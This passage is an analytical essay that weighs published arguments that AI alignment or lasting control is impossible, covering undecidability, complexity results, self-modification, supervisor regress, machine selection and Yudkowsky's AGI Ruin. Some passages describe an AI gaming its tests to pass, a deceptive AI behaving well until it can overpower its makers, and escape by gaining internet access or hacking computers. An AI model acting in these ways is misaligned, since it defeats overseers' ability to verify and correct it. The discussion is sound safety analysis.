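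Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people deal with other undecidable problems by accepting approximate solutions, and that in the best case we would face "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" in deciding whether a machine is harmful. Haider, in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, repeats their proof as a compelling argument that perfect containment is "fundamentally impossible", but also recommends accepting a small error rate. Whether people should accept one depends on the standard of safety they set. But even this concedes more than necessary, because a cautious checker can make all of its errors by refusing harmless runs and never clear a harmful one.

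### Machines that always stop

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) try to build on the distinction between judging any given AI and designing one. They begin by showing that no verifier can correctly tell whether every AI is aligned. If one could, somebody could build an AI that runs the verifier on its own code, misbehaves if the verdict is "aligned" and behaves well if the verdict is "misaligned". The verifier would be wrong about that AI, just as the halting procedure is wrong about Contrary.

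They conclude that developers should build AIs from components already proved aligned, combined only through operations that preserve alignment, rather than take an arbitrary trained model and try to establish its alignment afterwards. This would produce an unlimited family of AIs, each with a proof of alignment.

Melo and colleagues also want every AI to be certain to stop. An ordinary neural network always finishes because it does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each input. If its inputs are L bits long, a checker could in principle try all 2^L of them. Language models finish too, because developers cap the length of their replies. But an agent, a program that calls a language model repeatedly until it completes a task, may never finish. Melo and colleagues propose a counter that forces the whole system into a final state after a set number of steps.

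This makes checking possible in principle without making it practical. A 100-character message has about 800 bits, so there are more than 10^240 possible inputs. Melo and colleagues say the limit should be something like 2^80 steps, not the 2^1,000,000 states of a machine with a million bits of memory. Even 2^80 steps would take nearly forty years on a million computers, each doing a billion steps a second.

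Their claim that guaranteed halting makes alignment decidable is true if the length of the inputs is limited, as in their neural network example, but not in general. Consider a program that takes a whole number n, runs T for n steps, does something harmful if T has stopped by then, and otherwise exits. This program always stops, but it is harmless for every n only if T never stops. Deciding whether it is safe on all inputs would therefore again solve the halting problem.

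Another proposal in the same paper avoids the difficulty by adding a second program, the "judge", which examines each output before release and replaces any it rejects with a harmless dummy. The judge needs to assess only individual outputs. If the original model always stops and the judge recognises harm, the combined system is aligned by construction, whatever the model outputs.

Melo and colleagues say the main difficulty is writing the judge. A harmful output doesn't always look harmful. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) gives the example of an AI that helps a drug company optimise a protein interaction, and a new pathogen later turns out to rely on a closely related interaction. No judge could have known this from the output. Großmann also cites Ball and colleagues, who found settings in which filtering a model's outputs is computationally intractable.

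### Trakhtenbrot's theorem and fixed systems

Jose Pascual Gumbau Mezquita, of the University Jaume I in Spain, answers Melo and colleagues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, a preprint from June 2026. His argument uses a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950, which shows that no algorithm can tell which statements of elementary logic are true in every finite structure. For example, the statement that somebody stands last is true of every finite queue, though it can be false of an infinite one.

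This proof also relies on the halting problem. We can record a program's run as a grid, with a row for each moment and a column for each cell of memory. For any program T, we can write a logical statement that is true of a grid when the first row shows T's starting position, each later row follows from the row before by T's rules, and T has stopped in some row. A finite grid that satisfies this statement exists if and only if T stops, so the statement's negation is true in all finite structures exactly when T runs forever. An algorithm that recognised every statement that is true in all finite structures would therefore solve the halting problem.

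Gumbau Mezquita concludes that restricting AI to finite machines doesn't help a verifier who wants a guarantee for all possible finite hardware configurations. But he grants that certifying "any specific, fixed finite structure is decidable", because a checker can search through everything the structure could do.

The theorem does not refute Melo and colleagues, because a developer who wants to certify one machine of known size doesn't need a method that works for every size, just as an engineer can certify a bridge without a formula for all bridges. Gumbau Mezquita responds that an AI that modifies itself won't remain the system that was checked. This objection concerns how long a certificate stays valid, not whether anyone can obtain one.

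His other objection is that even a fixed system may take too long to check. He compares the task to chess, which has about 10^44 positions. Each position has a correct verdict (a win for White, a win for Black or a draw), but no computer could work through them all. He says that checking safety in a fixed environment is PSPACE-hard in the worst case. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, but possibly only over an enormous time. Most researchers believe that no fast method solves all of them, although nobody has proved it.

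Gumbau Mezquita adds that only some safety specifications are this hard. He slightly overstates the result when he writes that some specifications have no procedure faster than exponential time. He assumes only that some problems in PSPACE can't be solved in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. That leaves open procedures whose running time grows faster than polynomial but slower than exponential.

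### How hard checking can get

For real computers, which have finite memory, results about computational difficulty are more relevant than undecidability. Jasper Yao's *The Alignment Trap*, a preprint from June 2025, states that verifying the perfect safety of an AI's policy, the rule that determines its output for each input, is coNP-complete. For problems in the class coNP, a "no" answer always has a proof that can be checked quickly, in this case an input that produces a harmful output, but confirming a "yes" may require ruling out every input.

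The proof turns each logical formula into a policy that reads in the facts and does harm whenever the formula is false. The policy is therefore safe if and only if the formula is true in every case. The formula "it is raining or it is not raining", for example, is true whatever the weather, and checking two cases is enough to show this. A formula about 300 separate facts has 2^300 cases, and every known method has to check a vast number of them for at least some formulas.

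Yao argues that the difficulty remains even if people tolerate a small error rate. Yao also argues that the rate society will demand of powerful AI, about one failure in a billion, is in the intractable range for any sufficiently complex system. But the theorem covers only tolerances below the lowest nonzero error rate the system could have. For a system with 100-bit inputs, that lowest rate is one bad input in 2^100, or about 8 × 10^-31, which is far smaller than one in a billion. One in a billion is below the lowest rate only for systems with fewer than 30 input bits, and a laptop could test every input to such a system.

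For larger systems, testers can draw inputs at random. About three billion tests without a failure would give 95% confidence that the error rate is below one in a billion. This is statistical evidence, not proof, and it assumes that the inputs in use resemble the test inputs. Yao rightly objects that a capable, misaligned AI would look for weaknesses to exploit, so it would not encounter the inputs that make it fail at random.

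That objection explains why an AI must be safe on its worst input, but not why we should expect developers to build the policy that is hardest to check. The theorem is about the hardest policies in a large family, and a developer who wants a certificate has good reason to choose one that is easier to check. Yao lists this as one of three options and calls it shaping capability. Yao also writes that the results are "not a declaration of impossibility", although the abstract calls one of the results "Computational Impossibility". According to the preprint, a computer-checked version of the main theorems was still in progress.

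*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) organises such results around three desirable properties of a verifier. A sound verifier never certifies a misaligned system, a complete verifier never rejects an aligned one, and a tractable verifier finishes in polynomial time. Agarwal argues that no verifier can have all three properties, but that any two are possible together. Exhaustive solvers are sound and complete but can take exponential time. The cautious checker is sound and tractable but incomplete. A verifier that always answers "aligned" is complete and tractable but useless, because it also certifies every misaligned system.

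Agarwal relies on an earlier proof that verifying even simple properties of ordinary feedforward neural networks is NP-complete, so no fast method is known for the hardest cases. Agarwal also applies Rice's theorem to systems that can carry out any computation and concludes that their alignment is undecidable. But Agarwal notes that deployed language models have fixed limits on their input and on the precision of their arithmetic. They therefore can't carry out every computation, and the undecidability result doesn't apply to them.

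Agarwal also presents a "statistical barrier", which is less convincing. A verifier with limited time can test only finitely many inputs, and some misaligned system will pass all the same tests as an aligned one. In Agarwal's example, each system takes a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if it is greater than some threshold. A system counts as aligned if its threshold is at most 0.05. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 behave identically except on inputs between the two, so a tester who tries no inputs there can't tell them apart.

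But a tester who knows the standard could try 0.05. An output of 1 proves that the threshold is below 0.05, so this one test certifies every aligned system except the one whose threshold is exactly 0.05. A verifier could also read the threshold in the code without running any tests. Agarwal points out in the introduction that people can prove a sorting algorithm correct for every list, and they do it by reasoning about the code. The barrier applies to testers who see only a system's outputs and don't know which inputs to try, but not to verification in general.

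Großmann reports an even more discouraging result from Bergsträßer and colleagues about transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. For one idealised kind of transformer, verifying even simple properties is EXPSPACE-complete, so the hardest cases need memory that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Großmann argues that alignment is not solvable, but acknowledges that worst-case results "do not imply that every restricted system or alignment property is hard to verify".

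| Work | What is undecidable or hard | What it leaves open for one system | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alfonseca and colleagues | Telling, for every program and input, whether a run will harm people | A proof about a chosen program | Peer-reviewed, *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* |
| Melo and colleagues | Telling, for every AI, whether it is aligned | Checking a machine that always stops and has inputs of limited length, though this may take too long | Peer-reviewed, *Scientific Reports* |
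| Gumbau Mezquita | Certifying a property across all finite configurations | Checking any one fixed configuration, which may be intractable | Preprint |
| Yao | Verifying perfect safety quickly for every policy in a large family | A quick proof for an easier policy | Preprint |
| Agarwal | Verifying alignment quickly for every feedforward network, or at all for every system that can carry out any computation | Sound certificates from a verifier that rejects some aligned systems | Preprint |

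### Uncertified and unsafe

These theorems rule out letting developers train whatever they like and relying on a universal checker to clear every safe AI and stop every dangerous one. Neither faster computers nor a cleverer checker would change this, even if the checker were a superintelligence. A perfect checker is possible in principle for AIs of limited size, but the hardness results give strong reasons to doubt that it could ever be fast enough.

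Undecidability results don't rule out certifying that a particular superintelligence is safe. To rule that out, a critic would have to show that no system capable enough to be a superintelligence can be verified. Alfonseca and colleagues claim something close to this, that restricted programs would be too weak to be useful, but they don't prove it.

The theorems also don't show whether an uncertified AI would do any harm. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, the unlimited search is harmless, although nobody can certify it today. Gumbau Mezquita likewise distinguishes the undecidability of verification, which concerns every possible verifier, from the insecurity of a particular system, which depends on how that system behaves.

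Alfonseca and colleagues point out that nobody can prove that opening an app on a phone won't set off a chain of events that ends with the launch of nuclear missiles. People open apps anyway, and nothing of the kind has happened. Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that such practical confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, but admit that computability theory can't settle the question. Their doubt is reasonable. Billions of uneventful uses are good evidence that opening an app is safe, but there is no such record for superintelligence, and an AI that wanted to cause harm might behave well until it could succeed.

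A certificate wouldn't remove every danger either, because it covers only the property that somebody wrote down. The proof for seL4 shows that the code meets its specification. If the specification left out something important, the code could fail in that respect and the proof would still be valid.

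## Arguments that control cannot last

A safety certificate describes an AI at the time it was checked, and the AI may change afterwards. In his 2022 paper, Yampolskiy concludes that people "cannot permanently control more intelligent agents". He says this is because no safe design exists, not because people might overlook one. Control could last a century without being permanent, so his argument has to explain why control must eventually fail.

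### Four kinds of control

Yampolskiy argues that each of the four kinds of control in his car example fails. Explicit control fails because of the order "Disobey!" and because people give ambiguous or malicious orders that an obedient AI would carry out. Delegated control fails because the AI makes all the decisions. He calls implicit and aligned control "intermediates" that trade safety against control without guaranteeing either. He also considers merging people with machines, but expects the human brain to become a bottleneck that the combined system eventually drops.

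One reader of Von Wendt and Ellen's online summary of the paper objected that it treats two extreme cases and dismisses everything between them. The objection is fair. Suppose a hospital lets its pharmacists query a doctor's prescription but not change it. The doctor gives up a little control, since she sometimes has to wait, but her patients become much safer. Neither her control nor their safety is guaranteed, but the arrangement is better than either extreme. Yampolskiy would need to show that every such compromise with a superintelligence ends in disaster, but he shows only that none is perfect.

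His best example of a weaker party faring well is a baby, whose far more capable parents look after it. He agrees that babies are much better off with parents than without, but points out that the babies are not in charge. He objects that people would lose their freedom if an AI cared for them in this way. That may be a good reason not to build such an AI, but it doesn't show that one is impossible, and an AI that reliably cared for people would count as aligned.

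Yampolskiy also considers only the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He reasons that anyone who can control such a system can control easier ones. But even if the hardest case is hopeless, people might still be able to control a superintelligence that they prevent from modifying itself. He leaves the easier cases to future work.

### Predicting, explaining and verifying

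In the 2022 paper, Yampolskiy also argues that nobody can fully predict, explain or understand what a superintelligence does, or verify that it is safe.

His argument about prediction is a proof by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions, and so would be just as intelligent. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so nobody can predict its decisions.

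At most, this rules out predicting every specific action. A beginner at chess can't predict a grandmaster's next move, but he can predict that she will win and that she won't make an illegal move. People controlling an AI mainly need the second kind of prediction, about what it will never do. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical predictions can be better than chance. But the beginner's confidence depends on knowing that the grandmaster wants to win and will keep to the rules. If people don't know what an AI wants, they can use the same reasoning to predict only that it will achieve its goals.

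Yampolskiy claims that for some decisions, no explanation can be both completely accurate and comprehensible to people. He argues that a human brain has a finite number of possible states, and that some of the infinitely many possible minds have far more. A person couldn't represent such a mind in full, and so couldn't fully understand it.

The same is true of a laptop. With 8 gigabytes of memory it has about 2 to the power of 64 billion possible states, and its owner can still rely on a spreadsheet to add up a column. Engineers built the laptop from parts that people can understand one at a time. Developers don't design the inner parts of a neural network this way. Yampolskiy's worry is therefore reasonable for today's AI, but because of how people build it rather than how many states it has.

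His argument about verification relies partly on Rice's theorem and partly on practical obstacles. He quotes Jilk, who grants that people might prove a particular AI safe by hand, but they would have to repeat the work for every new version of the code. They would also need a complete model of the physical world to connect the AI's outputs with their consequences. He also quotes Muehlhauser, who says nobody can be 100% certain that a formal proof contains no errors. That is true, but it applies equally to proofs that control is impossible.

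Yampolskiy combines these limits using a rule from computer science that a problem is unsolvable if solving it requires solving another problem known to be unsolvable. The rule is valid, but it applies only if control requires the same thing that is impossible. Perfect prediction, complete understanding and absolute certainty may all be impossible, and perfect control may depend on them. To extend the conclusion to good-enough control, he would have to show that good-enough prediction, understanding and verification are also impossible.

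### What Yampolskiy proves and what he collects

Much of the paper consists of quotations about impossibility from other fields, including economics, physics and the search for extraterrestrial life. Yampolskiy quotes directly to avoid bias, but he concedes that he is "forced to cherry-pick" and asks readers to consult the originals.

Some of the quoted theorems cover something narrower than controlling an AI. Conant and Ashby proved that a regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must have the same structure as the system it regulates. Yampolskiy infers that people would have to model a superintelligence to control it, and that they can't. But the theorem describes the best possible regulator. A thermostat keeps a room comfortable by measuring only its temperature, without a model of the furniture or the weather.

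The physicist David Wolpert proved that, under his precise definition of "control", no two distinguishable devices can control each other. This rules out mutual control, but people want only one-way control over AI. Wolpert also proved that no general-purpose controller can work perfectly in every situation, but this does not rule out imperfect or specialised controllers.

Armstrong and Mindermann's result is more relevant because it affects a real proposal, Russell's plan to have machines learn human values by watching people. They proved that nobody can work out what a person wants from behaviour alone. If someone loses a game of chess, she may have wanted to win and played badly, or wanted to lose and played well, and her moves fit both explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the machine also needs assumptions about how people's actions relate to their wishes. Designers could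 supply these, but might get them wrong.

In reply to the point that engineers can choose which AI to build, Yampolskiy estimates the chance that safety-minded researchers will build the first general AI. About 10,000 people attended a leading machine learning conference and perhaps 100 went to its safety workshop, so he puts the share of safety-minded researchers at 1%. He then supposes that they are ten times as productive as their colleagues, which gives them about a 9% chance (0.1 ÷ 1.09). This treats the builder as a random draw from the conference's attendees, weighted by productivity. Even a correct estimate of who will build the AI would not show that a safe design is impossible.

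| Claim | Support in the paper | What the support establishes |
|---|---|---|
| No AI can obey every order | Proof by paradox | Some orders contradict themselves |
| Nobody can predict a superintelligence's decisions | Proof from the definition of superintelligence | At most, nobody can predict all of them exactly |
| Nobody can fully understand some minds | Counting argument | Complete understanding has a limit |
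| Results from other fields rule out control | Quoted theorems and opinions | Particular methods, or perfect control, are impossible |
| The first general AI probably won't be safe by design | Estimate from conference attendance | A guess about who will build it |
| Every security system eventually fails | Generalisation from past failures | Failures are likely, at an unknown rate |

The claim about security systems is closest to what Yampolskiy says now, when he asks for a "perpetual safety machine". The 2022 paper calls the underlying idea the Fundamental Thesis of Security: if a security system hasn't failed, "just wait longer".

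### How risk accumulates

Whether waiting longer guarantees a failure depends on how the risk changes. Let p_t be the probability that control fails catastrophically in year t, given that it has lasted until then. The probability that it survives T years is the product of the chances of getting through each one:

S(T) = (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p_T)

If the risk is 0.1% every year, the chance of surviving 1,000 years is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. After 5,000 years it is below 1% and keeps falling towards zero. But suppose the risk is 1% in the first year and halves every year after that. The yearly risks then add up to 2%, and the chance of surviving for ever is about 98%.

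Control has a chance of lasting forever if and only if the yearly risks of disaster add up to a finite total, assuming no single year is certain to bring disaster. It isn't enough for the risks to shrink. If the risk each year is 1% divided by the number of the year (1% in year 1, 0.5% in year 2, 0.33% in year 3 and so on), the total grows without limit and control is certain to fail eventually. Even so, the chance of survival would take more than 10^29 years to fall to one half.

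| Yearly risk | Survival after 100 years | Survival after 1,000 years | Survival for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% every year | 90% | 37% | 0% |
| 1% divided by the number of the year | 95% | 93% | 0% |
| 1%, halving every year | 98% | 98% | 98% |

These figures are illustrations, since nobody knows the real risks. They show that the argument from accumulated error needs a reason why risk can't fall fast enough. It also needs an estimate of how soon control would fail, because "never fails" is a strange standard. Even without AI, an asteroid could destroy humanity in any year, and if that risk never fell, humanity would be certain to die out eventually.

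Engineers can make some risks fall very quickly. Suppose a computer has a 1% chance of giving a wrong answer. With three computers and a majority vote, the chance drops to about 0.03%, and with five to about 0.001%. Adding two computers every year would therefore keep the total risk over time finite. But this works only if the computers fail independently. If all five have the same mistaken goal, a majority vote will not correct it.

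Yampolskiy thinks that risk won't fall, because every safety patch brings new vulnerabilities and because control declines as capability grows. Complexity alone doesn't keep risk from falling. Airliners have become far more complex since the 1960s, and fatal accidents per flight have become much rarer. The more worrying difference is that aviation became safer because investigators learned from crashes, while nobody could learn from an AI failure that killed everyone. The risk from a superintelligence would have to be low on the first critical try and then fall without that kind of feedback.

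This also states precisely what the impossibility proof that Yudkowsky once described would have to show, which is that the total risk over all of an AI's modifications to itself can't stay low.

### Whether safety survives self-modification

An AI that rewrites itself is the best candidate for a permanent risk, because each new version might be less safe than the old one. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita argues that no algorithm can determine in advance whether a new version will be less safe.

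He represents self-modification as a rule, Φ, that takes any program x and returns its next version, Φ(x). Write S(x) for "x is safe". He asks which programs keep their status, so that the new version is safe if and only if the old one was:

S(x) ↔ S(Φ(x))

He proves that no algorithm can answer this for every program, given three conditions:

1. What the new version does depends only on what the old version did, and not on how somebody wrote the code.
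2. The rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one.
3. A program that never outputs anything counts as unsafe, and its next version is unsafe too.

The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property that a program keeps its status as safe or unsafe, which depends only on the program's behaviour. The silent program has this property, because it was unsafe and stays unsafe, while the safe program that becomes unsafe lacks it. It follows that no algorithm can recognise the property in every case.

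Gumbau Mezquita draws two conclusions, neither of which follows from the theorem. The first is that no algorithm can decide whether the next version of a system will be safe, even if people know that the current one is. The second is that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can be given lasting certification, and he regards such a system as no longer generally intelligent.

His own example shows why. He counts a program as safe if it gives an answer for every input, and his rule produces a new version that can answer only the input 0 and runs forever on all others. Every new version is unsafe, so an algorithm that always predicted "the next version will be unsafe" would always be right. Nobody can decide in general whether the current version is safe, but the conclusion assumes that people already know this.

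A different rule of self-modification supports a weaker form of the first conclusion. Under this rule, a harmless program that only prints the text of some other program, T, is followed by a version that runs T and harms people if T ever stops. All such programs are plainly safe at first, but an algorithm that could tell which of the next versions are safe would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do. So for some rules of self-modification, knowing that an AI is safe now doesn't give people a general way to find out whether its next version will be.

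The second conclusion is false as stated. Suppose that version 1 of a program returns the number 1 for every input, and each new version returns a number one higher. The program's behaviour never stops changing, but a single short proof covers every version, because each does nothing except return a number. The rule could ruin other programs, as the theorem requires, without affecting this sequence. A counter isn't intelligent, but intelligence is not part of the theorem, so the claim that nothing generally intelligent could have such a proof needs a separate argument.

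### Changes that come with a proof

People could apply the same idea to an AI by letting it make only changes that it can prove safe:

1. People certify the first version, which includes a small program that checks proofs.
2. The AI proposes a new version, with a proof that it is safe and leaves the checker untouched.
3. If the checker accepts the proof, the new version takes over. If not, the old version carries on.

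If the checker's logic is sound, every version is safe. Nobody needs to predict which improvements the AI will find, because no improvement runs without a proof. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that his theorem "simply does not apply" if people restrict the AI to a small, fixed set of changes that preserve safety. He doubts that rechecking each version with a proof solves the logical problem, since no general guarantee covers the rechecking. But a sound checker can misjudge some changes and still keep the AI safe if, like the cautious checker discussed earlier, it errs only by refusing safe changes.

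The method requires the AI to give up improvements that are safe but have no proof, or only a proof too long to find, and these could include the most valuable ones. The AI must also wait for the checker, because if a new version starts working before the check is complete, an uncertified AI is running until then. Yampolskiy expects AIs with fewer restrictions to win any competition, so a developer who accepted these restrictions might fall behind one who didn't.

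Löb's theorem implies that a consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic can't prove that everything it proves is true. Yampolskiy quotes a passage suggesting that this may prevent an AI from proving that its successor is safe. The difficulty arises if the successor will act on its own proofs, because the present AI would then have to show that such proofs can be trusted. A fixed checker avoids this, since people decide once to trust its logic and the AI never has to prove that the logic is trustworthy. But the AI can't use the checker to justify replacing it with a more powerful checker.

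There is a known way to preserve safety through self-modification, so lasting safety isn't logically impossible. The main difficulty is practical, because someone must first write down what "safe" means and prove that the initial version meets the definition, and nobody yet knows how to do either for a large neural network.

Replacing proofs with tests would take less work but give much weaker assurance. Gumbau Mezquita describes a sequence of AIs in which version t behaves well on the inputs 0 to t and badly on all larger ones. If testers try exactly the inputs 0 to t on each version, every version gets a perfect score despite being unsafe. He doesn't expect this to happen by accident, but an AI with knowledge of its tests and the goal of passing them could do something similar on purpose. A long record of perfect scores therefore wouldn't show that the yearly risk was falling.

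### Supervisors for supervisors

If people can't watch a superintelligence closely enough, another AI might do it for them. Yampolskiy objects that the supervisor would have to be at least as intelligent as the AI it supervised and would need its own supervisor, and so on without end. He compares this to needing a well-controlled "super-superintelligence" before anyone can build a controlled superintelligence.

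Gumbau Mezquita turns this regress into a theorem. A supervisor that sees only a limited sample of an AI's behaviour will miss harm outside the sample. He argues that an adequate supervisor must therefore be a general AI too, able to run any program, and he assumes that it modifies itself. It is then undecidable, by his earlier result, whether the supervisor will remain correct. Adding another supervisor repeats the problem one level up, so the AI at the top is always uncertified.

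But a supervisor that can run any program doesn't have to rewrite itself. The theorem assumes that it does, so the regress never starts if people forbid self-rewriting. A supervisor also doesn't have to be as clever as the AI it checks. A sudoku that takes an hour to solve may take only a minute to check, and a simple program can likewise check a proof that only a superintelligence could have found. Because the program checks a proof instead of sampling the AI's behaviour, one finite proof can cover infinitely many inputs.

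This answer works only for tasks where people can get a proof. Researchers have other plans for using AI to supervise AI, such as having two systems debate in front of a human judge. Gumbau Mezquita argues that every such plan fails because the supervisor is either too weak to see the harm or too powerful for anyone to certify. But debate is meant to catch more mistakes, and it can do so even if nobody certifies the debaters. His theorem doesn't establish whether debate would catch enough of a superintelligence's mistakes, which is a question for experiments.

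### Selection among machines

Remmelt Ellen, who co-wrote the summary of Yampolskiy's paper, and his mentor Forrest Landry offer a different reason why risk can't keep falling. Their theory, introduced in *Substrate Needs Convergence*, holds that a self-sufficient AI would slowly evolve towards expanding itself until it made the Earth uninhabitable, and that building such an AI without this result is "impossible in principle". The "substrate" is the material something is made of, which is silicon and metal for machines and living tissue for people.

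The argument is meant to apply even to an AI that starts out aligned. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, which sets it out without endorsing it, grants initial alignment because an unaligned superintelligence would probably kill everyone sooner. The argument has five main premises:

1. The AI runs and repairs everything it depends on, including mines, chemical plants and chip factories, without human workers.
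2. Its parts wear out and its software keeps learning, so the parts and code vary over time.
3. Variants whose effects help them to persist or multiply become more common, whether or not anyone intended this.
4. The conditions that help machines to persist and multiply differ from the conditions that people need to live.
5. The AI can't detect and correct enough of these effects to stop them from building up.

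If all five are true, the environment gradually changes to suit the machines, and people die, even if no part of the AI has that goal. Suppose two programs run chip factories, and one happens to let slightly more toxic waste escape, which makes its factory cheaper to run. That factory expands, the new factories run copies of its program, and pollution increases.

A commenter replied to Ellen that an aligned superintelligence would notice this danger and choose a policy that prevented it, particularly if it had no rivals. In the discussion of *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, another reader argued similarly that creating and maintaining such protections takes intelligence, so a superintelligence should find control easier than people do. The reply was that this objection rejects premise 5 but does not challenge the earlier premises.

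Ellen defends premise 5 by arguing that no system can track all its own side effects. Watching the effects of one piece of code takes many others, each with effects of its own. The watching also takes time, during which a tiny disturbance may grow into a large one. Worse, if the AI removes every harmful variant it detects, the harmful variants that remain are the ones it can't detect.

Premise 5 requires more than the plausible claim that no system can track everything. Ellen himself asks whether more control is possible than is necessary. The AI in the factory example could measure the poison in the river and shut down any factory that exceeded a limit, whatever had caused the leak, without following every molecule.

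Cancer offers evidence for both sides. Cells that divide too fast can outcompete their neighbours and cause cancer, so selection does act among the parts of a larger whole. Yet most people's bodies suppress cancer for decades without tracking every molecule. Elephants have dozens of times as many cells as people but die of cancer less often, so a larger system isn't always harder to keep in order. But this suppression is never perfect, and an AI would have to protect people for much longer than an elephant lives.

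All five premises are at least partly empirical. The first is a forecast about technology and economics, and people could make it false by continuing to do essential work themselves. The second is certainly true to some degree, because everything wears out, but computers can copy stored code almost perfectly and check each copy against the original. Ellen answers that this doesn't help with newly learned code, which has no correct original. The third is close to a logical truth once there are variants that copy themselves, but how fast selection works is an empirical question.

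The fourth premise is weaker than it looks. Computers work over a wider range of temperatures and pressures than people can survive, and they don't need oxygen. So machines could tolerate a world that would kill us, but this doesn't show that they need one. Chip factories require extreme conditions, but they create them inside sealed equipment while the staff next door breathe ordinary air. For the premise to hold, selection would have to favour changing the whole planet over changing the inside of a building. It might, for example if clearing farmland for power stations let the machines multiply faster.

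*On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety* makes the stronger claim that a barrier keeping machines away from the living world would have to be perfect for all time, because one "pinhole" would let through machines that multiply and consume everything. By the survival formula, the barrier could be imperfect as long as the yearly risks added up to a small total. Not every pinhole would be fatal, either, since an aligned AI on the human side could destroy the first few machines before they spread. The risk in any year is therefore the chance of a breach multiplied by the chance that nobody contains it.

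Landry estimates that selection among self-sufficient machines would cause extinction across the whole ecosystem in less than 500 years. Ellen argues that this selection would be much faster than biological evolution because machines can copy code quickly and reuse existing abilities. But an aligned superintelligence could also detect and correct problems much faster than biological evolution does. The argument depends on whether selection is faster than correction, and no theorem about computation or control settles that.

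## The claim that proposals fall short so far

Yudkowsky expects superintelligence to kill everyone, but he doesn't think any limit in logic, computation or evolution makes this certain. In *AGI Ruin*, he writes that if we had a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing all the simple ideas that turned out to work, we could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. MIRI has since given the essay a new introduction but kept this passage.

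### The textbook and the first critical try

Yudkowsky illustrates the kind of idea the textbook might contain with an example from the history of neural networks. Each layer of a network applies a simple function to numbers before passing them to the next layer. For decades, most networks used an S-shaped curve called the sigmoid. During training, a correction signal travels backwards through the layers, and each sigmoid multiplies it by the slope of the curve, which is never more than 1/4. Ten layers of sigmoids therefore shrink the signal by a factor of at least 4^10, or about a million, unless other parts of the network compensate. Researchers later switched to the ReLU, max(x, 0), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Its slope is 1 for every positive number, so the signal can pass through many layers at full strength.

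The ReLU takes one line of code, and researchers could have used it decades earlier if they had known how well it worked. Yudkowsky thinks there are equally simple ideas in alignment, and that developers will build the first superintelligence without them.

This seems to conflict with another of his claims, that general intelligence has a simple core and alignment does not. Training pushes an AI towards the core of intelligence, because false beliefs lead to failed predictions, but he sees no similar pressure towards goals people would like. The two claims are compatible if the textbook's ideas are techniques that engineers apply on purpose. The ReLU was such a technique, because training would never have turned a sigmoid network into a ReLU network.

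Researchers who used sigmoids lost time, but they survived to try something else. Yudkowsky argues that a bad choice on the first critical try would kill everyone. His examples of AIs capable enough to make a try critical include one that could get onto the internet without permission and pay somebody to mix the ingredients for microscopic machines, and one that could build something smarter than itself on computers it had hacked. People can learn from their mistakes with weaker AIs, but he doubts that the lessons will carry over to these more capable ones.

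Yudkowsky's main reason is that developers can't train an AI by letting it kill people and then correcting it. They have to train it in safe conditions and hope that it still behaves well in dangerous ones. Some problems may not appear until then, because an AI has no real opportunity to overpower its makers until it is capable enough to succeed. Another problem is that an AI might deliberately behave well to deceive its makers. Lacking better information, Yudkowsky guesses that this problem is typical in how early it appears, so about half of all alignment problems will first appear after it, when good behaviour is no longer reliable evidence that the AI is aligned.

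One reply to *AGI Ruin* proposes testing AIs in simulated worlds with planted loopholes, to expose any AI that would try to escape. Yudkowsky expects that training an AI not to misbehave in a simulated world would produce only narrow fixes, which would fail once the AI became superintelligent. Experiments on weaker AIs can test part of this prediction about training, but not the part about superintelligence.

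There is also a deadline for solving alignment, because rival developers will soon catch up, so people could die of a problem that has a solution. Similarly, a hiker without a map can freeze to death overnight in a blizzard, a hundred metres from a mountain hut she could have reached in two minutes if she had known the way.

### A pivotal task with less than a 50% chance of disaster

Yudkowsky would accept an AI that could carry out "some pivotal superhuman engineering task" with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He also wants "justifiable cause to believe" that the AI won't kill everyone, so a safe AI would not be enough if its makers had no good reason to think it was safe.

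This is extremely lax by ordinary standards, since it would allow a 49% chance of human extinction. He isn't asking for a proof of safety, or for an AI that shares human values exactly. He thinks nearly all the difficulty is in getting from certain extinction to anything better, and that a team that managed this could probably reduce the risk to below 5% with slightly more effort. He doesn't explain why that further reduction should be so easy.

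The hard part of the standard is that the task must be "pivotal", meaning that it prevents everyone else from building an unaligned AI that destroys the world. Yudkowsky's example is an AI that builds microscopic machines to burn every GPU, the type of chip that developers use to train AI. He chose it as a mild overestimate of how powerful the AI would have to be, and he doesn't recommend doing it.

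Yudkowsky points out that without this condition, a sponge would meet the standard, because it has no chance of killing a billion people. But a sponge wouldn't stop another company from destroying the world six months later. Similarly, a boat with less than a 50% chance of sinking is much harder to build if it must cross the Atlantic on its first voyage than if it never leaves the harbour.

An AI that could burn every GPU could also kill everyone, so its makers would have to rely on its not wanting to. They couldn't let it practise, because the world would notice the first failed attempt. Yudkowsky also thinks they couldn't check its plan beforehand. He argues that if people understood the plan well enough to foresee all its effects, the AI would be much weaker than they are in that field.

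Yudkowsky concludes that no "pivotal weak act" exists, meaning a task that an AI too weak to be dangerous could perform and that would still stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. His support is that people have looked for such a task and failed, and that there is no reason to expect one, which is not enough to rule out every possible task. His argument that people couldn't check a powerful AI's plan is also too strong, because people can often check an answer that they couldn't have found, such as a mathematical proof. The argument is more convincing for a plan that acts on the whole world, because nobody has a complete list of what could go wrong.

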